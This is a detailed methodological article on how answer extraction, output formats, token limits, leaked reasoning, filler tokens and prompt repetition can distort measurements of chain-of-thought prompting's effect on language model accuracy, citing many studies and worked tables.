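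In *Say What You Mean*, a November 2024 reply published by .txt, a company that makes software for structured output, Kurt objected that the prompts differed between conditions. The plain-language prompt for Last Letter spelled out the answer format. A JSON-mode prompt for the same task included the instruction "You must use the tool" but named no tool and never mentioned JSON or the fields to fill in. Kurt also questioned the use of a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract answers. On one set of recorded plain-language outputs, measured accuracy was 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with Claude 3 Haiku, and 61% with a handful of more flexible patterns.

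Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama-3-8B with better prompts. Structured output scored slightly higher on all three: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on a task about tracking shuffled objects. These differences are too small to show that structure helps, since the 4-point gap on Last Letter is only 6 of its 150 test questions. The rerun is better evidence that the prompts caused the large losses, at least for this model.

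Kurt's objection about prompts is strong, but parsing failures don't explain all of the losses Tam and colleagues measured. Llama-3-8B lost 38 points on Last Letter in JSON, although the parser failed on only 0.15% of those outputs. Claude 3 Haiku's GSM8K score fell from 86.5% in plain text to 23.4% under a JSON schema (a specification of the required fields), but the parser failed on 60% of its JSON outputs, which could account for nearly the whole fall.

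The earlier dispute had mixed together two things: asking for a format in the prompt, and enforcing it with software that blocks any token that would break the format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated them in a larger test of ten models and four formats. A judge model marked the mathematics because the study's program had missed correct answers inside the markup. In 144 comparisons with free text on mathematics, science and logic, the six open models did significantly worse with structured output in 72 and significantly better in 4. Asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by a further 1.6. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, showed little or no loss when the prompt merely asked for the format.

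Tam and colleagues were right that structured formats can lower reasoning scores, and the loss remains even with better answer extraction. But enforcement is not the main cause, as Kurt argued. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) supports Kurt's point with a food-ordering task in which software must turn a request into items and quantities. Adding an enforced schema changed the accuracy of four models by between −1.7 and +4.3 points.

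Lee and colleagues also found that 71% of the structured outputs were shorter than the free-text ones, with a median difference of 162 tokens. In a CoT comparison, a structured format can suppress some of the reasoning that the evaluator wants to measure. Requiring JSON in both conditions does not solve this, because direct answers contain no reasoning steps for the format to cut. Letting the model reason in free text and converting the answer afterwards is safer. Among the open models, this two-step method did significantly better than one-step structured output in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worse in 2. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) combine free reasoning and structured answering in one output, using a trigger token to switch on the structured format.

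The same answer format can raise scores in one subject and lower them in another. On MMLU-Pro, Fan's detailed JSON format raised Haiku's score by 15 points in law, where it prompted the model to go through the options one by one, and lowered it by 13 points in physics. Each figure comes from a single run on 100 questions, so the sizes are uncertain. If only the CoT prompt used this format, an evaluator could easily mistake these changes for a difference in how much reasoning helps in each subject. Testing each format with and without reasoning can separate the two effects.

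### Examples teach the format in one condition only

Solved examples show a model both how to reason and how to format its answer. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that for recent strong models they mainly show the format. Prompts with examples usually scored no higher than zero-shot CoT prompts, even when the researchers varied the number of examples and how they chose them. If the CoT prompt has eight examples and the direct prompt has none, part of the measured gain may therefore come from learning the answer format.

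Kurt's work on Last Letter suggests how large this part can be. The original prompt had one example with two names, although every test question had four. Kurt replaced it with a four-name example and generated new outputs:

| Extraction method | Two-name example | Four-name example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict pattern | 35% | 65% |
| Flexible patterns | 61% | 66% |

The strict score rose by 30 points and the flexible score by only 5, so most of the improvement was probably in how the model wrote its answers. (Kurt also used different software for the new run, which may have contributed.)

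The chain-of-thought and direct conditions should use the same example questions in the same order, with the same final line. The direct versions omit the reasoning steps, as in Wei and colleagues' original comparison. If one condition is zero-shot, the other should be too.

### A token limit cuts off the longer outputs

A limit of a few hundred tokens is enough for a direct answer but may cut off a chain of thought before it reaches one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how this happens. An evaluator copies the limit from a setup for models without built-in reasoning, the reasoning model hits the limit before it finishes, and the program scores the unfinished output as zero.

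If a limit cuts off a share $t$ of the outputs, then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-t)\,a_{\text{finished}} + t\,a_{\text{cut}}$$

where $a_{\text{finished}}$ and $a_{\text{cut}}$ are the accuracies on finished and cut-off outputs. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), these were 99.0% and 31.8% for a model answering GSM8K questions with a 512-token limit. At those rates, a limit that cut off half the outputs would give a score of about 65%. The 99.0% probably overstates what the model would score with unlimited room, for the same reason that dropping unparsed answers inflates a score.

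Fan's results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show how the effect of a length limit can be mistaken for a failure of reasoning. On hard MATH problems, Haiku scored 88.7% in free text but 52.5% with a long JSON format, under the same limit of 2,048 tokens. The limit cut off 49% of the JSON outputs and none of the free-text ones. When Fan raised it to 8,192 tokens, the JSON score rose to 84.0%. This also helps explain why Lee and colleagues, who used a much simpler format, found no loss for the same model. Truncation does not explain why GPT-4o mini scored 28 points lower with the long JSON format, because none of its outputs hit the limit and raising the limit barely helped.

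Very short output limits can make a reasoning model almost impossible to score. *Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) tests whether models under pressure choose options that irreversibly harm living systems. Its quick test allowed only 16 tokens for a choice, and about 95% of the responses from two reasoning models contained no choice that the program could read. Northen and Wang then let the models finish reasoning and used a separate structured call to extract the choice, with one follow-up question if that failed. This gave usable choices for 96% to 100% of items on every affected model. These choices have no correct answers in the usual sense, but the same failure would affect an accuracy test.

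The remedy worked less well in a later survey of 11 open models. With a budget of 800 tokens, three of the newer models gave a readable choice on only 25% to 45% of items. Because none of the calls returned an error, Northen and Wang attribute this to the models failing to commit to an option. But the limit could also have cut off the reasoning, and truncated output does not normally return an error.

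### *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about length limits concerns an Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested models with and without built-in reasoning on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. Models without reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. Shojaee and colleagues took this collapse as a sign of fundamental limits in the models' reasoning.

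Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, that long solutions might not fit within the models' 64,000-token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution takes some 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. Models also sometimes stopped early, writing that they did so to avoid a long answer. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well, although the reply reports only a few trials. Lawsen also noted that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross by boat under rules about who may be left together. With a three-person boat, this is impossible for six or more pairs.

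The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant the reply as a joke and described it as full of errors, but Shojaee and colleagues addressed its objections in a revised version of their paper. They removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They argued that the remaining failures came too early for the length limit to explain them. With 10 disks, which take 1,023 moves, the first wrong move typically came within the first 100. In River Crossing, most models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves. Lawsen also conceded in the reply that most models collapsed before nine disks, well short of the theoretical limit.

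Independent tests mostly support Apple on Tower of Hanoi and Lawsen on the unsolvable puzzles. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, so no single output had to be long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it could handle 100 pairs with a four-person boat but struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a repeat of the Tower of Hanoi test with a 30,000-token limit, in which no output was truncated, and concludes that the limit was not the main cause of failure.

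Even without truncation, a model that understands the puzzle may collapse because small errors accumulate. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete 31 moves (five disks) without an error about 73% of the time, but 255 moves (eight disks) only 8% of the time. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that errors of this kind fit the collapse well on a variant of the puzzle. They don't fit all of Apple's results, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10. More recent models can also struggle with long sequences. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), frontier models scored 1% on problems with very long sequences of steps, although every request finished, and one scored 88% when it could write and run code.

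Only the results on small and medium puzzles are useful for a CoT comparison. The token limit is unlikely to explain these results, because the solutions are short and the models mostly stayed well below the limit. On the largest puzzles, both conditions score zero, so the measured CoT effect is zero regardless of what reasoning contributes.

### How to check for truncation

Before running a test, the evaluator should estimate how many tokens the shortest correct output needs, since this varies considerably by format and model. *Lost in Context* (2026) used a wordier format for Tower of Hanoi and counted about 25 tokens per move for Claude models. At that rate, 12 disks need about 102,000 tokens, well over the 64,000 available to those models, although the paper describes this puzzle as fitting within the limit.

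After the run, the evaluator should count how many outputs stopped because they hit the length limit. Model software usually records why each output stopped, which is more reliable than counting unparsed answers. In one evaluation in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), the two counts nearly matched: 9.6% of outputs hit a 1,024-token limit, and extraction failed on 9.8%. But in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the limit cut off 65% of responses on MMLU, while the parser failed on only 5% to 12%. Fan reports no extraction failures, even for the runs in which 49% of outputs hit the limit, because the program fell back on the last number in the text.

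An overall truncation rate can hide the problem, so the evaluator should report it for each condition and task. In this invented example, a short limit creates a reversal:

| Task and condition | Cut off at 1,024 tokens | Accuracy at 1,024 | Cut off at 8,192 tokens | Accuracy at 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, direct | 0% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Arithmetic, chain-of-thought | 35% | 58% | 1% | 84% |
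| Factual recall, direct | 0% | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| Factual recall, chain-of-thought | 3% | 71% | 0% | 72% |

With a 1,024-token limit, the CoT effect is −4 on arithmetic and +1 on recall. With a sufficiently high limit, it is +22 on arithmetic and +2 on recall. The short limit reduces the effect most on arithmetic because the model writes its longest chains there.

The evaluator should then raise the limit and plot accuracy against it, with a separate line for each condition and task. These are two real examples, the first from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) and the second from Fan's tests of Haiku with JSON:

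| Test | Token limit | Cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| | 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| | 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |
| Fan, Haiku with JSON | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

A limit is high enough when raising it further no longer improves accuracy and few outputs still reach it. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* recommends keeping truncation below 5%, but truncating even 4% of outputs in one condition could shift the measured CoT effect by up to 4 points, which is more than many effects reported outside mathematics.

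Sometimes a higher limit doesn't help. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) raised the limit for a small reasoning model from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and found that nearly as many outputs still reached the limit. Counting these outputs as wrong is reasonable because the model seems unlikely to ever finish them.

A short limit can also be the right choice for a test if the product has one. Srivastava and colleagues found that a 1,024-token limit cut the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning on basic mathematics from 72.2% to 53.5%. The standard Phi-4 scored 78.9% with about 380 tokens per answer. The 53.5% score is the relevant one for a product that must answer within 1,024 tokens, but it greatly understates the reasoning model's accuracy with a higher limit.

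## Did the model reason in one condition and not in the other?

A model told to give just the answer may still write out steps, and one told to think step by step may state an answer at once and spend the rest of the output justifying it. Either way, the two conditions differ less than their prompts do, so the measured CoT effect can be near zero even on a task where reasoning helps a great deal. Better answer extraction and a higher token limit won't reveal this. The evaluator needs a treatment check, which tests whether the model reasoned in the chain-of-thought condition and not in the direct one.

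### Four measures

| Measure | Sign of reasoning | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Output length | Many more tokens than the answer needs | Long outputs that contain no useful steps |
| Position of the answer | Steps come before the model first commits to its answer | An answer the model had settled on before writing it |
| Reflective phrases | "Wait", "hmm", "alternatively" | Plain working without such words |
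| Judge model | A second model labels the output as reasoning | Whatever falls outside the judge's idea of reasoning |

Output length is the easiest measure and often the most useful. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested two small open models on GSM8K, StrategyQA and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. When told "Do not show steps", the models wrote about one token per question, so they were clearly answering directly. When told to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 197 tokens on average and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote 245. They also dropped a task about translation errors because the models often wrote no chain of thought on it even when asked. Had they kept it, they would probably have measured a small CoT effect that had little to do with reasoning.

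The position of the answer matters mainly in the chain-of-thought condition. Tam and colleagues found GPT-3.5 Turbo putting its answer first in JSON. A long justification could still follow, so a length check might have missed this. The checking program should look for where the model first commits to its final answer. The first appearance of the option's letter is a poor guide, as it is in answer extraction.

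A model may also settle on an answer before it writes any steps, even if it states the answer last. To test for this, an experimenter can stop the chain after each step and ask for the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* reports the results for 200 GSM8K questions:

| Stopped after | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Step 1 | 2% | 2% |
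| Step 2 | 14% | 8% |
| Step 3 | 27% | 14% |
| Step 4 | 24% | 16% |
| The full chain | 56% | 49% |

The models rarely had the answer at the start, but the test probably understates what they could answer early. Mehrafarin and Konstas got 20% on GSM8K from the same 7B model with a direct prompt and 90% with chain-of-thought, so most of the correct answers still depended on the steps. On StrategyQA, the model scored 69% with a direct prompt and 74% with chain-of-thought, so many of its chains there may just justify an answer it would have given anyway.

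### Reasoning with the thinking switched off

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Lock Expert*, examined what Alibaba's Qwen3 models write with built-in reasoning switched off. They counted reflective words and had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, label outputs as showing no, implicit or explicit reasoning. For comparison, they did the same with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without built-in reasoning. MATH500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, and AIME24 contains problems from a 2024 mathematics competition.

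| Benchmark | Model | Average tokens | Reflective words, total | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 1,044 | 113 | Implicit reasoning |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 703 | 0 | No reasoning |
| AIME24 | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 4,677 | 24 | Implicit reasoning |
| AIME24 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,729 | 0 | No reasoning |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 1,245 | 196 | Implicit reasoning |
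| GPQA Diamond | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 775 | 0 | No reasoning |

So Qwen3-8B still reasoned on all three benchmarks with thinking off. The judge agreed with 92% to 98% of the word count's flags. These percentages don't measure how common the flagged outputs were. The MATH500 outputs contained only 113 reflective words in total, so at most 113 outputs contained one.

The "no reasoning" label is harder to accept. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number below 1,000, which takes only a few tokens to state. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used 1,729 tokens, so it was almost certainly writing out solutions in ordinary chain-of-thought, just without "wait" or "hmm". An evaluator who used these outputs as the direct condition would have reasoning in both conditions. The word count and the judge seem to detect the self-questioning style of reasoning models, while length also detects ordinary written-out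 steps.

A model's name is also an unreliable sign of whether it reasoned. Qwen3-4B-Instruct is a non-thinking release, yet Wang and colleagues found that it wrote 9,932 tokens per AIME24 problem.

### How leaked reasoning changes the CoT effect

Suppose writing steps adds $\Delta$ points to accuracy wherever the model does it. If the model writes steps in a share $p_c$ of the chain-of-thought outputs and a share $p_d$ of the direct outputs, then

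$$\text{observed effect} = (p_c - p_d)\,\Delta$$

This can distort a comparison between task families, because arithmetic may tempt a model to show its working more than factual recall does. In this invented example, reasoning helps far more on arithmetic, but the two observed effects are nearly the same:

| Task family | True gain from steps | Steps in CoT outputs | Steps in direct outputs | Observed effect |
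|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | +20 | 95% | 60% | +7.0 |
| Factual recall | +8 | 95% | 0% | +7.6 |

Dividing the observed effect by $p_c - p_d$ recovers the true gain only if steps help equally on every question. If the model tends to write unrequested steps on the questions where they help most, the result describes only the remaining questions, where the prompt changed whether the model wrote steps. Deleting the direct outputs that contain steps is worse because, like dropping unparsed answers, it removes a particular kind of question from one condition.

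It is better to fix the direct condition and run it again. The evaluator can add examples that contain only answers, start the model's reply with "Answer:" where the software allows it, or set a token limit that leaves room only for the answer. A token limit can produce unparsed answers, so the evaluator should count those too.

### The Wharton study: direct or default?

Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School tested direct, step-by-step and default prompts on five models without built-in reasoning and three with it. They ran each question 25 times, which also let them measure consistency. The table compares the step-by-step prompt with the direct one by average accuracy and by the share of questions a model got right in all 25 runs.

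| Model | Built-in reasoning | Change in average accuracy | Change in share right in all 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | +13.5% | Significant fall |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | No | +11.7% | +10.1% |
| GPT-4o | No | Between +4.4% and +11.7% | No significant change |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | No | Between +4.4% and +11.7% | −17.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | +4.4%, not significant | Significant fall |
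| o4-mini | Yes | +3.1% | No significant change |
| o3-mini | Yes | +2.9% | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3% | −13.1% |

All five models without built-in reasoning had higher average accuracy with the step-by-step prompt. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 also improved on the share of questions answered correctly in all 25 runs, because step-by-step answers vary more between runs and are sometimes wrong on questions the model usually gets right. Results for the reasoning models also depend on the threshold. o4-mini gained 5.6% on the share of questions it got right in most runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 7.1% on the share it got right in at least 90% of runs.

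These gains are measured against the direct prompt. The default prompt, which adds no instruction, splits them into two parts:

$$\text{step-by-step} - \text{direct} = (\text{default} - \text{direct}) + (\text{step-by-step} - \text{default})$$

The gain from asking for steps, measured against the direct prompt, has two parts. The first is what a model loses when the direct prompt stops it from answering in its usual way. The second is what a user gains by asking for steps. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke et al., 2025) reports that asking for steps "had little impact" on the many recent models that reason unasked. For these models the second part is small, so most of the gain must come from the first. The two parts can't be fully separated, because the default prompt also lacked the line that fixed the answer format.

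For many models, adding "Think step by step" to an ordinary prompt makes little difference, even where reasoning helps. The three models with built-in reasoning probably reasoned under every prompt, so neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning for them.

### The steps or the extra computation?

Even when a treatment check shows that only one condition contains reasoning, the gain could have two causes. The steps may contain something useful, such as an intermediate result. The extra tokens may also help regardless of their content, because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so 200 tokens of reasoning give it much more computation before it answers.

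Wei and colleagues tried to separate the two in 2022 with three control prompts. One had the model write only an equation before the answer. Another had it write a row of dots, as many as there were characters in the equation. In the last, the model gave its answer first and its reasoning afterwards. These are some of the accuracies for Google's LaMDA 137B, in percent:

| What the model writes | GSM8K | SVAMP (easier word problems) | Sports Understanding | Last Letter | Coin Flip |
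|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 59.5 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | – | – | – |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 61.6 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 30.7 | 63.0 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 85.8 | 77.5 | 99.6 |

The "answer, then reasoning" row is the most informative. Its prompt also contains worked reasoning, so accuracy should have risen here too if the examples helped only by activating relevant knowledge in the model. Accuracy barely rose, so the reasoning has to come before the answer to help much.

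Prompting for only an equation worked nearly as well as full reasoning on SVAMP but didn't help on GSM8K, where the hard part is turning the story into an equation. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. Asked for an equation, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. With full reasoning, it calculated that 25% more than 4 is 5 and reached the correct total of 9.

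The dots are weaker evidence than they look because they only matched the length of an equation, which is much shorter than a chain of thought, so they gave the model little extra computation. LaMDA also hadn't been trained to use them. Wei and colleagues showed that a short row of dots didn't help a 2022 model, but more dots might help a better one.

### Filler tokens since 2022

Researchers call such meaningless text "filler tokens". Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that models could use dots to solve two hard algorithmic tasks that they couldn't solve when answering immediately. But learning to use the dots was difficult, which fits Wei and colleagues' result for a model that hadn't been trained to use them.

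More recent models sometimes benefit from filler tokens without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tests models on tasks such as recalling two numerical facts and adding them. On that task, fifty dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting through 50 filler tokens raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question didn't help. This is expected if filler helps by allowing more computation on the question, since a model that reads from left to right can't start on a question it hasn't reached. It also makes it less likely that a longer prompt helps simply by being longer.

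The type of filler matters a good deal, which suggests that filler does more than add computation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares 17 types on four-digit multiplication. For Qwen3-235B, the types that did the most harm without examples worked best with five or ten examples in the prompt. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% with ten examples. Adding Fibonacci numbers raised this by 1.5 points, while adding the names of animals, fruits or colours cut it to almost zero. The model can still multiply after reading a list of fruits, so the list must have changed what kind of output it produced.

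*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports larger gains, of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and ARC. The 12.4-point gain is the best result across several models, six types of filler and a range of lengths, so some of it is probably luck. Using more than 64 copies of a special padding token severely lowered accuracy for three of the four models.

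Filler is therefore an imperfect control, and a failure with one type proves little. An evaluator should try several types and lengths on practice questions, then use the best one on the test questions. Extra computation still looks like a small part of the gain on multi-step problems. Filler raised scores by 3 points for DeepSeek and 8 for Kimi, while Mehrafarin and Konstas, using different models and tasks, measured CoT effects of 70 and 76 points on GSM8K.

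### Repeating the question

Chain-of-thought prompting also often leads models to begin by restating the question. This can help because a model processes text from left to right, so it can't use the end of a prompt when processing the start. If the answer options come before the question, for instance, the model first processes them without the question. A second copy of the prompt lets it process everything again with the whole question available.

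Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven commercial models by sending each prompt twice. When they asked the models not to reason, repetition won 47 of 70 tests and lost none. Their threshold for a win was loose (p < 0.1), but chance would have produced only a few wins and about as many losses. The largest gains came on two tasks they had designed to show the method's strength. One was finding the 25th name in a list of 50, where repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the content of the repeated text mattered.

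When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt won only 5 of 28 tests and lost 1. They suggest this is because the reasoning often repeats parts of the prompt anyway. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) shows a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-32B. Across five text benchmarks, repeating the question added an average of 3.09 points with direct-answer instructions but only 0.67 with default prompts.

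Some of the measured CoT effect may thus come from the model processing the question twice. Repeating the question in both conditions removes most of this advantage and adds little computation, since the model's outputs don't get longer. The correction will usually be a few points on ordinary benchmarks, but it could be far larger on tasks that involve searching a long list, where a big CoT effect might have little to do with reasoning.

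### Putting direct answers to a vote

A chain of 197 tokens uses as many output tokens as 197 one-token answers. A fair test of whether reasoning is a good use of computation would use the same amount for repeated direct answers and take the most common one, along the lines Sprague and colleagues proposed. Wei and colleagues did not include this control.

Voting helps when the correct answer is the model's most frequent answer but not its only one. If a model picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time, a vote among many answers is almost always right. If it instead picks one wrong option 60% of the time, the vote is almost always wrong.

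When answers are one token long, a vote among many random samples from the same prompt would nearly always choose the model's most probable token. Many evaluators use greedy decoding, which always outputs that token, so the vote adds nothing to a greedy score. The vote is a real alternative only if the answers come from different prompts, for example with reworded questions or reordered options. The evaluator should also count the compute used to read the prompt each time, which allows far fewer than 197 votes.

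A vote among direct answers can't close the gap with chain-of-thought (CoT) when the correct answer is almost never the model's most likely one. This is the case for Llama 3.1 8B on BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic, where it scored 0.4% answering directly and 66% with CoT. On Sports Understanding, the same model scored 74% directly and 79% with CoT, so a vote might well close the gap. This control is therefore most useful outside mathematics, because CoT effects there are small.

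### What corrupting the steps can show

Corrupting the steps of a finished chain also tests their content, and it keeps the amount of computation about the same. *The Last Word Often Wins* measures how much an explicit answer line can make the last steps seem more important than they are. On GSM8K, corrupting the last third of the chain, which includes a sentence such as "The answer is 24", cut Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%. With that sentence removed from the chains, the same corruption cut accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

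A further experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately:

| Reasoning in the chain | Answer line | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The answer line mattered much more than the reasoning. This doesn't show that the reasoning is useless, because the experiment measures how a model reads a finished chain, where it can copy the answer. When the model writes its own chain, it has no answer to copy until it produces one, and in the stopping test, accuracy mostly rose as the steps accumulated.

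With the answer line removed, the 3B model relied heavily on the chain as a whole. It scored only 6% without a chain, 90 points lower than with the full one. Corrupting any one third of the chain lowered its score by about 6 points at most, which could also be misread as a sign that the chain mattered little. The model could probably repair or work around errors in one part by using the rest, much as Jia and Mu's results on GSM8K suggested.

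Larger models are less likely to follow a wrong answer line when the reasoning before it is correct. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 followed the wrong line in 30% of cases, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so in 1%. Removing the answer line cut Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy on uncorrupted chains from 61% to 27%, so an experimenter who removes it should report this lower baseline as well as the effect of the corruption.

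### Does a direct score show all a model can do without steps?

In November 2026, Mehrafarin and Konstas reported a result that seems to suggest the answer is no. They altered a single hidden state, which is the list of numbers that a layer of the model computes at each token and passes to the next layer. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average direct accuracy over the 25 tasks from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% with chain-of-thought. Qwen 2.5 7B's direct accuracy rose from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% with chain-of-thought.

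For each question, they went through these steps:

1. They ran the model with a chain-of-thought prompt and saved its hidden state at every token it wrote (up to 400 tokens).
2. They inserted each saved state into a direct run of the same question, at the last token of the prompt, and let the model answer.
3. They compared that answer with the correct one. If it matched, they labelled the state "recovering", and otherwise "failed".
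4. They averaged the recovering states to get $c^+$ and the failed states to get $c^-$, and computed a direction $d \propto c^+ - 0.5\,c^-$.
5. They ran the direct prompt again, turned its last hidden state to point along $d$, and scored the answer.

Step 3 uses the answer key. For each question, the method tries an average of 185 states on Llama, finds which ones lead to the correct answer, and steers the model toward them. The model is then scored on that same question, which is very different from answering a question without help from the answer key.

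The Boolean Expressions task is to decide whether a logical expression is true or false. Llama scored 58% when answering directly, 84% with chain-of-thought, and 100% with each question's own direction, where it wrote only about three tokens. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all questions in the task, accuracy fell to 54%. We would expect this if each direction mostly pushed the model toward "true" or "false", whichever was marked correct, because averaging would cancel those pushes.

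Steering raised accuracy on GSM8K from 9% to 86%, which lucky guesses between two options can't explain because the answer can be any number. However, Llama's chain-of-thought accuracy was 85%, so the saved states came from a chain that had usually worked out the answer. The steered model also wrote 39 tokens per question on average. On one question, the direct prompt gave the wrong answer 121, while the steered model wrote "$21 + $50 = $71". That is a short chain of thought, so the steered model's accuracy does not measure answering without steps.

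Mehrafarin and Konstas acknowledge that their method needs the answer key. They claim that a suitable direction exists for most questions, and they tried two ways of finding one that didn't rely only on the question's own labels. Averaging the direction over many questions left Llama's mean accuracy at 46%, and using a program to predict the direction from the direct prompt gave no gain either. The averaged direction did help on two arithmetic tasks, raising accuracy from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from 0% to 48% on multistep arithmetic. An average over many questions can't contain each one's answer, so these gains are probably real. The most likely explanation is that the direction made the model write out some working despite the instruction not to.

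To be convincing, the experiment would need to build the directions from one set of questions, test them on another, and count any output with written steps as chain-of-thought. Until someone gets a large gain that way, the 85% is best read as what steering can achieve when the directions are built using the answers to the test questions.

The gains from filler and repetition are much smaller but are better evidence, because neither method uses the answers. They show that a plain direct prompt understates what some models can do without written steps. *Reading Between the Dots* reports that Kimi K2.5, when told not to reason in words, produced its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations was 45.8% when the filler was counting, compared with 28.7% without filler. Some of that difference may come from leaving out the other 29% of attempts. To measure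 how much a model can work out without written steps, an evaluator should therefore test direct prompts with filler and with a repeated question, as well as a plain one.

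## How should the experiment be laid out and analysed?

Extraction, answer format, length limits and leaked reasoning can distort the measured effect of chain-of-thought prompting, and comparing two prompts often changes several of these at once. A better experiment varies them separately on the same questions, keeps every output and compares the conditions question by question. Suppose an evaluator suspects that chain-of-thought prompting helps with arithmetic but harms factual recall, and has 500 questions of each kind.

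### Cross reasoning with format and wording

In a crossed design, the evaluator runs every combination of reasoning (off or on) and answer format (a fixed final line or left open). Each of these four combinations gets four wordings, for a total of 16 prompts. With 1,000 questions, that makes 16,000 outputs per run. The direct and CoT versions of a wording should differ only in the instruction about steps.

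The experiment should use more than one prompt wording, because the choice of prompt can affect accuracy more than chance variation between runs does. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) tested 17 prompting strategies on thermodynamics questions and found mean accuracies from 36% to 54%, with run-to-run scatter of about 3 points. Some of these strategies set a persona or changed how much the model reasoned, so rewording alone would probably have a smaller effect.

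An evaluator who has stored the full outputs can usually try another extractor without new runs. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) rescored chain-of-thought outputs from five small open models on ARC-Challenge. Prompts without chain-of-thought averaged 79.6%.

| How the program read the CoT outputs | Mean accuracy | Apparent CoT effect |
|---|---|---|
| First character of the output | 14.2% | −65.4 |
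| Search for phrases such as "Final answer: C" | 75.5% | −4.1 |
| Second call, restricted to the letters A to C or D | 80.8% | +1.2 |

The first-character rule fails because a chain of thought often opens with a word like "Let" or "Looking". Most of the gap between the other two rows comes from one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, which repeated itself until it hit a 256-token limit. Even the +1.2 can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because the CoT prompt also changed the format and the allowed length.

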